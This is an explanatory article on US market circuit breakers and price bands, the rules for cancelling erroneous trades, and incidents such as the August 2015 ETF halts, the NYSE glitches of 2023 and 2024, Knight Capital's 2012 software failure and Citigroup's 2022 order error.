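The rules for reopening then slowed the recovery. NYSE Arca, the listing exchange for most funds, limited how far the price in a reopening auction could be from the last price before the halt. This limit, called a collar, was meant to prevent a wild reopening price. But when the last price was badly wrong, the collar kept the new price close to it and left many buy orders unfilled.

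An example shows how this could produce one halt after another. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a share, but a burst of selling has pushed its share price down to $35, where trading pauses. Buyers now offer close to $50. For simplicity, assume the collar and the price band are both 5 percent wide.

| Step | Highest auction price allowed | Upper band after reopening |
|---|---|---|
| After the pause at $35.00 | $36.75 | $38.59 |
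| After a second pause | $40.52 | $42.54 |
| After a third pause | $44.67 | $46.90 |
| After a fourth pause | $49.25 | $51.71 |

The fund goes through four pauses, three of them on the way up, before it can trade at $50 again. This takes at least 20 minutes, and anyone who sells at the first reopening gets $36.75 for a share worth $50.

At the time, the bands were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of the day, to let prices respond to overnight news when trading is most volatile. That morning, the change in width made matters worse because a Tier 1 fund could fall in steps of 10 percent before 9:45 a.m. but then had to recover in steps of 5 percent.

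The bands also let shares in large companies fall a long way without a halt. Six of the 41 largest companies traded more than 20 percent below Friday's close soon after opening, and only one of the six had a pause. The bands started from Monday's opening price, so they didn't account for most of the weekend's fall. A share that closed at $100 on Friday and opened at $88 on Monday had a lower band of $79.20, so it could lose more than a fifth of its Friday value before reaching a limit.

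The market-wide circuit breaker failed to trigger for a different reason. Since 2013 its first threshold has been a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close, and the published index fell only 5.2 percent that morning. The index used prices from each share's main exchange, and Friday's closing prices for New York-listed shares that had not yet opened there. The holdings of the largest S&P 500 fund, valued at live prices from all venues, were down as much as 8 percent. If the index had used those live prices, the rule would have stopped all share trading for 15 minutes. Nobody knows whether that would have helped, since the prices in that fund had passed their opening level again by 9:40 a.m.

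### Who lost, and how the rules changed

Many investors had sold with market orders. Those who sold a fund far below the value of its holdings lost the difference to the buyers. Unlike the penny trades of 2010, many of these trades were at prices the bands permitted, and traders told Financial Advisor that some prices should not have stood. A price band can prevent the worst trades, but an investor who sells at a bad price just inside the band may be unable to recover the money.

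Opinions differed on whether the bands had failed. The fund industry's association, ICI, argued that halting had worked but reopening had not, because each exchange had its own reopening rules. It also blamed the stock markets rather than the design of the funds. ICI had an interest in that conclusion, but a large share of the halts came while prices were rising, which supports its complaint about reopening. Financial Advisor reported that the SEC study also found that Arca's collars had slowed the funds' rebound.

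Regulators and exchanges changed the weakest parts of the process, starting with the reference price for shares that opened without a trade. The processors had been using the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which could be far from what a share was worth. Suppose a share is worth $40, but the only quotes at 9:30 a.m. are a bid of $10 and an offer of $50. The midpoint is $30, and even a band of 10 percent on either side allows trades only between $27 and $33, so nobody can trade the share at $40. An amendment approved in April 2016 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's close, and the processors began using the close that July.

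In 2015, other venues could resume trading a share ten minutes after a pause began, even if the listing exchange had not reopened it. The plan's twelfth amendment, which the SEC approved in January 2017, ended this, so that a single auction sets the price at which trading restarts. Under the amendment, if the exchange reopens a share with no bid or no offer, or reports that a technical fault prevents it from reopening, the processors use the band that the share had reached before the pause as the reference price.

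NYSE also widened Arca's reopening collars and introduced automatic extensions of halts. In the example above, these changes would let the exchange keep the fund paused until the auction could reach a price close to $50, instead of having to reopen it at $36.75 with most of the buyers still waiting. A fund may stay closed longer after a single halt, but it is less likely to reopen at a bad price and halt again. The current plan also no longer doubles the bands at the opening.

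### Ten thousand pauses a year

Pauses are now routine, mostly in smaller companies' stocks. The LULD Operating Committee, made up of representatives of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, counted 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 per trading day. The 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015 roughly equal the number in a typical month and a half of trading in 2025.

| Event | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
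|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29.2% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22.5% |
| Straddle states | 882,426 | 1,038,459 | +17.7% |

In 2025 there were about 11 pauses for every 100 limit states, nearly the same as the year before, so the 15-second wait was enough about nine times out of ten. The large number of straddle states is less important. A share is in a straddle state when, for example, the best bid is below the lower band but the best offer is still inside the bands. Nobody is trying to trade at the limit, and the usual cause is a wide gap between quotes, especially early in the day. The listing exchange may pause a share in this state if trading looks abnormal.

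In 2025, 17 percent of the pauses came in the first 15 minutes of trading, which is less than 4 percent of the trading day. Tier 2 companies with share prices of at least $3 made up 41 percent of the securities but had about 65 percent of the pauses. The roughly one thousand Tier 1 companies together had fewer than one pause every two days, so shareholders in large companies will rarely encounter one.

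The committee concluded that the bands did not need recalibrating. Its numbers are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it, because a count of pauses does not show how many gave buyers time to return and how many merely delayed a justified price change. To find out, the committee would need to compare prices before and after each pause, as Moise and Flaherty did for the plan's early years.

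The committee's figures also don't fully explain why pauses increased. In Tier 2 companies, where most pauses occurred, average quote volatility, which measures how much quoted prices move from second to second, fell by 1 percent. But the median rose by 11 percent, so the typical company became more volatile. The extra pauses may have come from that change, more news or thinner trading.

### Bands for the night

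The bands have so far applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. New York time. US exchanges have been preparing to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. Some off-exchange venues already offer overnight trading and generally reject orders priced more than 20 percent away from a fixed price. Trading is much thinner overnight than during the day, so one mistaken order can move a price further.

The exchanges responded with the *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), which Nasdaq filed on behalf of all of them on 27 May 2026. The SEC received no comments on it and approved it on 5 August in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The amendment introduces overnight bands in two phases.

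In the first phase, bands apply from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. and stay fixed all night. The listing exchange calculates them from two reference prices: the official close and the last standard-lot trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower price, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher one. Suppose a share closes at $50, the company announces poor profits at 5:00 p.m., and the share trades at $40 by 7:45. The overnight bands are then $32 and $60. Using the closing price alone would have put the lower limit at $40, leaving no room for a further fall. For leveraged funds, the exchange multiplies the percentage by the fund's leverage, so a fund with threefold leverage has bands of 60 percent.

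Low-priced shares get wider bands relative to their price, because each band must be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 for shares that closed below $1. This minimum applies to any share below $15. The exchanges chose it so that low-priced shares would not have bands only a few cents wide. A $10 share can trade between $7 and $13, which is 30 percent either way. A $2 share's lower band would be below zero, so it offers no protection.

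The biggest difference from the daytime rules is that trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches an overnight band. Venues must prevent trades outside the bands, but trading inside them can continue. The listing exchange may order a halt if, for instance, orders keep arriving outside the bands. That halt lasts until the overnight session ends, so a share halted at 10:00 p.m. cannot trade again until 4:00 a.m. The exchanges expect too few buyers and sellers at night to hold a reliable reopening auction. Their caution is understandable after 2015, when funds reopened at poor prices, which caused further halts.

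Fixed bands can also stop a price from adjusting to news. If a stock closed at $50 and still traded at that price at 7:45 p.m., and a bidder then offers $70 a share for the company, the upper band stays at $60 all night. Shareholders can sell for at most $60 or wait until morning. During the day, the stock would pause, reopen in an auction and get new bands around the new price. The exchanges accept this drawback because they expect it to arise rarely. They end the bands at 4:00 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to the company announcements that often come before the market opens. From then until 9:30 a.m., the plan has no bands, although trading is still thinner than during the day.

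The evidence that fixed bands will seldom matter comes from Blue Ocean, an existing overnight venue. Nasdaq estimated that on an average night the bands would affect no S&P 500 shares, 0.6 funds and 0.4 other shares, or less than 0.1 percent of volume. But Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20 percent from its reference price, so we can't tell from its trading records how many people wanted to trade further away. Nasdaq acknowledged this problem and used moves of 18 percent as a stand-in. An average night is also a poor guide to a night like the one before 24 August 2015, when bands would be needed most.

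The second phase is meant to fix the flaws of the first. The exchanges plan to study overnight trading in 2027 and propose new rules in time to introduce them by the end of that year. They expect the data processors to calculate bands that move with the market, as they do in the daytime, possibly with smaller percentages that differ between tiers.

The SEC's order gives 6 December 2026 as the expected start of the overnight bands, if the processors' systems are ready. In early December, Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X were still planning to begin overnight trading on the evening of the 6th, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. The main New York Stock Exchange is keeping its existing hours. dpa-AFX's *Nasdaq Moves To Nearly Round-The-Clock Trading With New 23/5 Schedule* lists the bands among Nasdaq's planned safeguards, although the amendment allows exchanges to open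 at night without them.

Trades made overnight will count towards the next trading day, so a purchase at 10:00 p.m. on Monday belongs to Tuesday and, under the one-day cycle, settles on Wednesday. Exchanges therefore have more hours before settlement to find and cancel a mistaken overnight trade than one made on Tuesday afternoon, although the people who made the overnight trade may be asleep for several of those hours.

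## Rules for cancelling trades, and the New York Stock Exchange errors of 2023 and 2024

The exchanges were slow to announce the 60 percent limit for cancelling trades on 6 May 2010 because they needed time to agree on a percentage, according to BATS, one of the exchanges. In September 2010, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body set fixed percentages for future cancellations.

Most of the percentage limits in the new rules were already in the old ones. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010), officials could previously cancel only trades that were at least 3, 5 or 10 percent away from the reference price, depending on the share price, but they were free to choose a higher limit. The new rules took away most of that freedom and added a 30 percent limit for the largest events.

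| Securities with suspect trades within five minutes | Share price | Distance at which a trade is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | $25 or less | 10% |
| Fewer than 5 | $25 to $50 | 5% |
| Fewer than 5 | Above $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 | Any | 10% |
| 20 or more | Any | 30% |

The reference price is usually the price of the last trade before the disputed one. If a share last traded at $40 and the mistake is isolated, the exchange cancels sales at $38 or less and purchases at $42 or more. The wider limit for large events makes sense because a fall in many shares at once is more likely to have a real cause. That limit, 30 percent, is still much narrower than the one applied to the trades of 6 May. Had the exchanges used it then, they would have cancelled the sale of Procter & Gamble shares at $39.37 and more than 4,000 other sales that they let stand.

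Pauses in individual stocks, which had begun that June, needed their own rule because some trades could go through before every venue had stopped. The exchanges judge these late trades by how far they are from the price that triggered the pause. If a $40 share falls 10 percent to $36 and pauses, the 5 percent limit is $34.20, so a late sale at $35 stands although it is 12.5 percent below the original price. An industry association objected that this roughly doubled the range of bad prices at which trades would stand. The SEC replied that exchanges should cancel a trade only if its price was odd enough to alert both sides to a possible error.

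### Requests, rulings and appeals

A firm that has made a mistake must report it quickly. MIAX's *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023), one exchange's request form, allows 30 minutes from the time of the trade. Under NYSE Arca's rule, the exchange then notifies the other side, generally within another 30 minutes. An exchange officer may ask both sides to supply written evidence within 30 minutes, and each side can ask to see what the other sent. After the ruling, a firm has 30 minutes to appeal. In events involving five or more securities, the exchanges start the review themselves.

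Under these deadlines, a buyer may not learn for an hour that someone has disputed her purchase, and by then she may have sold the shares.

### The trader in the middle

Suppose a share trades at $40, and an investor sells 1,000 shares with a careless market order that executes at $28. A trader buys them for $28,000. Ten minutes later the price has recovered, and she sells the shares at $39.50. The exchange then cancels her purchase but not her sale, because the sale took place at a normal price. She now owes 1,000 shares that she does not have, and the price has risen to $41.

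| Treatment of the $28 trade | Trader's result | Careless seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| It stands | $11,500 gain | $28,000 |
| The exchange cancels it | $1,500 loss | 1,000 shares, now worth $41,000 |
| The exchange changes its price to $38 | $1,500 gain | $38,000 |

Losing the $11,500 windfall may be fair, since the trader could see that the price was wrong. The $1,500 loss is harder to defend. If a takeover bid had pushed the share to $55 before the exchange told her, she would have lost $15,500 on a position she never chose to take.

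Four of the nine firms and associations that commented on the 2010 rules wanted exchanges to correct the price instead of cancelling the trade, because traders would then keep the positions they thought they had. But a correction could make a buyer who had set a limit of $28 pay $38. The SEC approved the cancellation rules as a first step. MIAX's form lets firms ask for a price adjustment instead of a cancellation.

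Fixed limits can change what the trader bids, though they do not help her once the exchange has cancelled her purchase. If she knows that the exchange will cancel an isolated trade at $38 or less, she can bid $38.10 and be fairly sure of keeping the shares. The careless seller then gets $38.10 instead of $28. She could not have known which bids were safe from cancellation under the improvised rule of May 2010.

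She still cannot always be sure that her trade will stand, because she cannot count the affected securities while she is trading. If she pays $30, 25 percent below the earlier price, her purchase stands if 20 or more securities are affected and is void if only 19 are. The fund industry's association also worried that someone might deliberately cause an erroneous trade in one more security to raise the limit from 10 to 30 percent. The SEC answered that it would pursue manipulation.

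Officials also kept some discretion over the reference price, which BATS thought critical because the last trade is sometimes a bad guide. Knight Capital, a large trading firm, wanted principles instead of numerical limits, particularly for rarely traded shares and for days with important news. Fixed limits work best for an obvious mistake in an otherwise calm market, and less well when nobody can say what the price should have been.

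### Do cancellations reward carelessness?

One objection to cancelling trades is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. In the example, the investor who sent the careless order gets her shares back, and the trader who made no mistake loses money. A broker that expects its mistaken trades to be cancelled has less reason to pay for software that checks orders before they go out.

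The rules limit this protection oddly, by covering large errors but not small ones. A mistaken sale at $38.50 stands and costs the seller $1,500, while a mistaken sale at $28 costs her nothing if the exchange cancels it. Moving the price to $38 instead of cancelling the sale would work more like an insurance deductible, because the seller would always bear the first 5 percent.

The objection is weaker when the exchange caused the bad price. Investors cannot prevent an exchange's software fault, though they can use limit orders to protect themselves from bad prices. But the exchange also has less incentive to prevent faults if it can cancel the resulting trades and leave other people with the cost. Compensation and fines can restore some of that incentive.

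### Prevention replaces most cancellation in 2022

Once price bands covered all listed shares, exchanges had two standards for a bad price, and these often conflicted. A smaller company's share trading at $60 had a band of 10 percent, which allowed sales down to $54. The cancellation limit was only 3 percent, or $58.20. A sale at $57 could therefore fall within the band and still be cancelled.

Traders had asked for a single standard since before the price bands began. The exchanges waited until the SEC had made the bands permanent and ended the double-width bands at the opening, which it did in 2019. All US share exchanges changed their rules together on 1 October 2022, according to MIAX's *Notice of New Clearly Erroneous Execution Rule 2621 Effective October 1, 2022* (2022). During regular hours, a trade inside the bands now stands unless it falls under one of a few listed exceptions. Outside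 those hours, when there were no bands, exchanges kept their power to cancel trades.

The exchanges mainly argued that a band prevents bad trades, which NYSE Arca called "superior protection" in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022). In the earlier example, a 5 percent band on the $40 share would keep the careless order from executing below $38, so the trader would never buy at $28 and there would be no trade to cancel.

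This works only if the bands are in the right place, and the exceptions cover cases in which they are missing, ignored or wrong:

- The bands do not apply to the trade, as in an opening auction, or the data processors have failed to produce them.
- A fault at an exchange lets a trade happen outside the bands.
- The reference price is wrong after a share reopens without an auction, or because of a new listing or a corporate event such as a share split.

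Another exchange's filing, published by the SEC (2022), gives an example of a wrong reference price. A company replaces every ten of its $5 shares with one new share, which should be worth $50. Trading opens at $5 by mistake, and the price bands are $4.50 and $5.50. Every trade within the bands is at about a tenth of the right price, so the exchange may use $50 as the reference price instead and cancel those trades.

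### January 2023: 2,824 missing auctions

Less than four months later, a failure at the New York Stock Exchange led to bands in the wrong place. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) reconstructs what happened. On the evening of 23 January 2023, staff switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. Afterwards, they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, so the backup kept running. An automatic check at about 11:00 p.m. failed, partly because the backup was still on, but staff attributed the failure to unfinished maintenance and marked the check as passed.

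During the night, the backup system sent the consolidated price feed a quote with a price of zero for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 securities. Staff noticed that both systems were running, shut down the backup at 1:48 a.m. and restarted the main system. But the main system counted a security as already open if the feed had published a New York quote for it that day. Because of the zero quotes, it treated 2,824 opening auctions as finished before they had begun.

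At 9:30 a.m. the exchange went straight to ordinary trading in those securities. It automatically cancelled orders meant only for the auction, and the remaining orders traded at whatever prices were available. One company's share price swung by more than 27 percent within milliseconds. BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE fined $9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market* (2026) reports that prices fell at least 10 percent in 81 securities and that the companies affected included Walmart and McDonald's.

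The bands then started from these bad first trades, and 84 securities soon paused. The pauses were a clear sign of a problem, but staff confirmed that each one had followed the rules and did not ask why the bands were so far from normal prices. At 9:48 the exchange told the market that its status was normal. Staff discovered the missing auctions at 10:09, 39 minutes after the open, and at 10:53 they still did not know how many securities were affected.

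The exchange cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities. According to its statement, reprinted in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), a trade was void if it took place after 9:30 but before the exchange received the bands, and if it was further from the reference price than the band's percentage would have allowed. Suppose the reference price was $100, the percentage was 5 percent, and the first trade took place at $80. A sale at $80 before the bands arrived was void. The new bands were then $76 and $84, 5 percent either side of $80, so a sale at $80 a moment later was within the bands and not void under this test.

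The exchange made most of the cancellations the same day and planned to process the rest on the 25th. At the time, shares settled two days after a trade, so the second batch was due a day before settlement. Under today's one-day cycle, it would have been due on settlement day.

The exchange paid more than $5.77 million to member firms that claimed for losses. In March 2026 it agreed to a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that the exchange had broken its own rule on opening auctions and had no written procedure for checking that auctions had taken place. The exchange now checks directly that they have. It also requires a second person to approve any decision to override a failed system check, and its main system keeps its own record of completed auctions.

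### June 2024: Berkshire Hathaway at $185.10

The bands were wrong again on 3 June 2024, this time because of a problem at the data processor that calculates them for New York-listed shares. The Consolidated Tape Association, the group of exchanges that oversees the processor, was introducing new software. According to The Stack (2024), it reported faulty bands between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. and fixed the problem by switching to a backup data centre that still ran the old software.

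Trading in about 40 stocks was halted by mistake. Around 9:50 a.m., about a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares went through at $185.10, although the shares had closed at $627,400 the previous Friday (Bloomberg's *Volatility Halts Hit Numerous NYSE-Listed Stocks in Error* (2024)). How this happened remains unclear. Joe Saluzzi, co-founder of a trading firm, objected that even faulty price bands should not have let trades skip all the better-priced orders in between (Markets Media (2024)).

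The New York Stock Exchange said it would cancel all Berkshire trades made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30, which is exactly 3 percent below $622,390, the approximate price before the fault. Fortune (2024) reported that the buyers could not appeal. A mistaken halt is harder to put right than a mistaken trade, because the exchange can void the purchase at $185.10 but cannot give investors back the time when they could not trade.

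The larger losses came after the halt. Trading in Berkshire shares stayed halted until 11:35, and the price feed still showed $185 as the last price. Many small investors sent market orders to buy, apparently hoping to pay about that much. The shares reopened at $648,000 and reached $741,971 within 98 seconds, then fell by more than $100,000 in a few seconds. They ended the day at $631,110.

The bands allowed this because Berkshire is in Tier 2, where they are set 10 percent above and below the average price of recent trades. The upper band started at $712,800, based on the reopening price of $648,000. As buyers paid more, the average rose and raised the band. The average had to reach only about $674,500 to allow a trade at $741,971.

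Interactive Brokers, whose customers had made many of these purchases, asked the exchanges to cancel them. The exchanges declined at about 6:30 p.m. because the 2022 rules did not let them cancel trades inside the bands. The broker took over many of the trades at its own expense and claimed compensation from the New York Stock Exchange, which refused the whole claim on 25 June. Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024) reports a loss of about $48 million.

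Interactive Brokers' chief executive, Galik (2024), says in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* that some other firms received compensation. The exchange's compensation rule, described in a memo by NYSE (2022), applies to losses from a system failure that occurs while an order is being executed. The exchange may have refused to compensate Interactive Brokers because it thought that orders executed after the reopening did not qualify, but the broker's notice gives no reason. Regulators do not appear to have imposed a penalty for the June failure.

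Galik asked the SEC to let exchanges cancel trades inside the bands again in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only if a majority of exchanges agreed. He argued that nobody can foresee every way a complex market may fail. A $48 million loss gave him a reason to want this change, but his point is fair. Under the old 3 percent limit, even the reopening price would have been far enough from $622,000 to count as an error.

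Cancellation would also have hurt some of the people who sold to his customers. Suppose a market maker sold one share short at $700,000 and bought it back at $650,000. If the exchange cancelled only the sale, the market maker would be left with a share bought for $650,000 that closed at $631,110. The customers had sent orders with no price limit for one of the most expensive shares in the world, which Galik himself called unwise. Moral hazard does not explain their behaviour very well, since the exchange would have cancelled the bargain they were hoping for.

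Galik's other proposals would prevent such trades instead of reversing them. For shares above $10,000, he suggested a band of 5 percent or $25,000, whichever is less, which would have put the first upper limit at $673,000. He also wanted the reference price after a technical fault to take into account the last orderly price before the fault. More simply, the exchange could have cancelled the $185 trades and corrected the displayed price before it reopened the shares, and many customers might then have withdrawn their orders. It did not cancel the trades until nearly 4:00 p.m., more than four hours after reopening.

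## Knight Capital, 2012: trades that stood, and the kill switches that followed

For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. The fault was in one firm's software, whereas the New York Stock Exchange errors began in systems that the whole market shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, and most of the trades stood.

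### An old function on the eighth server

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a program called SMARS, which sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new trading programme for small investors that day, and Knight had written new code so that its customers could take part. Their orders carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting that told SMARS to use the new code. Knight had reused a flag that once switched on Power Peg, a function it stopped using in 2003 but never deleted from its servers. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg.

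When Knight still used Power Peg, a counter tracked the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

Knight installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS.

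The 212 customer orders that went through Power Peg led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight made nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, at a rate of almost 1,500 a second. By the time it stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

Buying so much so quickly is expensive because the buyer's own orders raise the price. Suppose a share trades at $40 and Knight's orders drive it to $44, so that Knight pays $42 on average. Once the orders stop, the price drifts back to $40 and Knight has lost $2 a share. Selling the shares then pushes the price down further. The final loss was about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion that Knight had bought and sold.

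### 97 emails and an unlinked limit

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails in response to some customers' flagged orders for early trading. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to find the fault after the opening either.

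The unwanted shares also showed up in Knight's accounts. Trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order went into a temporary account with a $2 million limit. Senior staff saw large positions building up there when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

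The $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at an even rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have been reached almost at once. A limit that low might have halted normal business on a busy day. But even a limit of $500 million for the whole firm would have stopped the orders after about three and a half minutes. If losses rose in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $35 million instead of $460 million.

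One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit. For SMARS, the firm relied instead on checks made before orders reached the program. It had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those going in. That comparison would have revealed thousands of child orders for a parent order that was already complete. A separate cap on prices, 9.5 percent from the best national quote, did not apply to orders that customers had sent before the opening, which included all 212 orders.

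Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used data from a disaster-recovery test to quote live prices. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Why going back to the old version made it worse

Staff tried to find the fault while SMARS was still sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Going back to the previous version is a common response to trouble after an update, because that version is known to have worked.

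Removing the new code from the seven servers spread the fault to them. They again contained Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag that switched it on. More parent orders now set off endless child orders, as they had on the eighth server.

The old version had been harmless the week before only because no orders carried the flag. By the time Knight restored it, customers had begun sending a new kind of order that did. To restore it safely, Knight would also have had to block those orders or remove the flag from them. Disconnecting SMARS would have been simpler and would have worked whatever the cause. But Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

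Disconnecting would also have forced customers with valid orders to wait or go elsewhere, and SMARS normally accounted for 1 percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. A technician who does not yet know how much money the firm is losing can see a quick repair as the more cautious choice.

### Why most of the trades stood

The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of the 154 stocks. Under their 2010 rules, when an event covered 20 or more stocks, they could cancel only trades at least 30 percent away from the reference price. Few of Knight's stocks moved that far. The SEC counted 37 in which the price moved more than 10 percent and Knight made up more than half of the trading. Settlement did not prevent the exchanges from cancelling more, because trades made that Wednesday were not due to settle until the following Monday.

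Suppose Knight's orders pushed a $40 share up to $46. An exchange could have cancelled the purchase if the mistake had affected only that stock, but it affected 154, and the rules allow a larger price move before cancellation when many stocks are involved, so the purchase stood. The wider limit makes sense on a day of real news. On 1 August the cause was a software fault, but the people selling to Knight at $46 had no way of knowing that, and a 15 percent rise was not extreme enough that they should have guessed.

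Many of Knight's counterparties had probably traded again by the time anyone understood what had happened, so cancelling the trades would have hurt them to rescue the firm that had made the error. Knight could have prevented the error cheaply with a second technician or one more automatic check.

Knight had opposed fixed numerical limits when the exchanges proposed them in 2010. Officials with more discretion might have cancelled more of its trades or decided that a firm of its size should bear the losses from its own mistakes.

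The loss left Knight short of the capital that regulators require brokers to hold, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO. Knight's orders also caused some other investors to pay more or receive less than they otherwise would have, while others got a better price. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

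### Limits and switches for trading firms

That settlement was the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010, and its main requirements were already in force when Knight failed. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their systems must block:

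- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders with a mistaken price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

Each broker chooses its own limits. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. This was a drafting mistake that he had not noticed.

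The Market Access Rule relies on the broker's own software, which may itself be broken. After Knight's failure, US exchanges began to offer kill switches that run on the exchanges' computers. A firm can typically ask an exchange to cancel its open orders and refuse new ones, or set a limit at which the exchange will do this automatically. The clearing firm that guarantees its trades can often do the same. But each exchange monitors only its own market, so a firm with a limit of $100 million at each of ten exchanges could build up almost $1 billion in unwanted shares without reaching any of those limits.

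Since 2018, MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities trading, has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. The UK kept this requirement in its own rules after leaving the EU. The switch must let a firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders in an emergency. The firm's compliance staff must be in contact with the people who can use it.

| Control | What triggers it | Who can use it | Open orders | Existing positions |
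|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule limits | An order that breaks a limit | The broker's software, automatically | The rule's limits block new orders only | Remain |
| Exchange kill switch | A request, or a limit set in advance | The firm, and often its clearing firm | The exchange cancels those on its own market | Remain |
| European kill switch | An emergency, as the firm judges it | Authorised staff at the firm | The firm cancels all of them | Remain |

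All three controls leave existing positions unchanged. If Knight had cut off SMARS after five minutes, it would still have had to sell hundreds of millions of dollars of unwanted shares, and selling them would have required a working connection to the market.

### The cost of stopping a healthy firm

A firm that trips a kill switch by mistake can lose money because it can no longer hedge, which means offsetting the risk of one trade with another. Suppose a market maker buys 50,000 shares of a fund from customers at $50 each, for a total of $2.5 million. It would normally sell index futures within seconds to limit its loss if the market fell. If a false alarm cuts it off before it can do that, a 4 percent fall in the market costs it $100,000.

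The US bank Citigroup had a similar incident in May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large banks and investment firms. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares of one company from another bank to Citigroup, and Citigroup's London unit arranged to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The two orders would have cancelled each other out, but each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit for a single order, so the exchange rejected both.

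Citigroup's staff noticed that the exchange had rejected the purchase, but did not see until after the closing auction that it had also rejected the sale. They split the purchase in two and got an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, into the auction. Without the sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as intended on each order, but neither order was safe to execute without the other.

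A false alarm can also hurt the rest of the market. If kill switches trip at many firms on the same volatile afternoon, buyers disappear, as they did when firms' systems stopped on 6 May 2010. A firm that knows which program is at fault can reduce this risk by cutting off only that program or desk, as one trading group at Knight did, instead of stopping all its trading.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022: from $58 million to $444 billion

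Four years after the mishap with the paired orders, Citigroup made a far larger mistake that tested both its limits and its ability to cancel. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at its London unit wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade in futures on a world share index. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK regulator that oversees conduct in financial markets, and the PRA's notice describe what happened next.

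The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value in dollars. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. A data feed was down that morning, so the screen used a price of minus 1 for each unit. The trader checked the one field that depended on this price, saw minus 58 million, and mistook it for the expected value of the sale.

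At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the 711 were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override. The most useful soft block applied to baskets with a total value above $100 million. Because of the missing data, its warning, near the bottom of the list, showed only that the value could not be found. The trader overrode the soft blocks without reading all of them. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

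| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm's system refuses | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup actually sells | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

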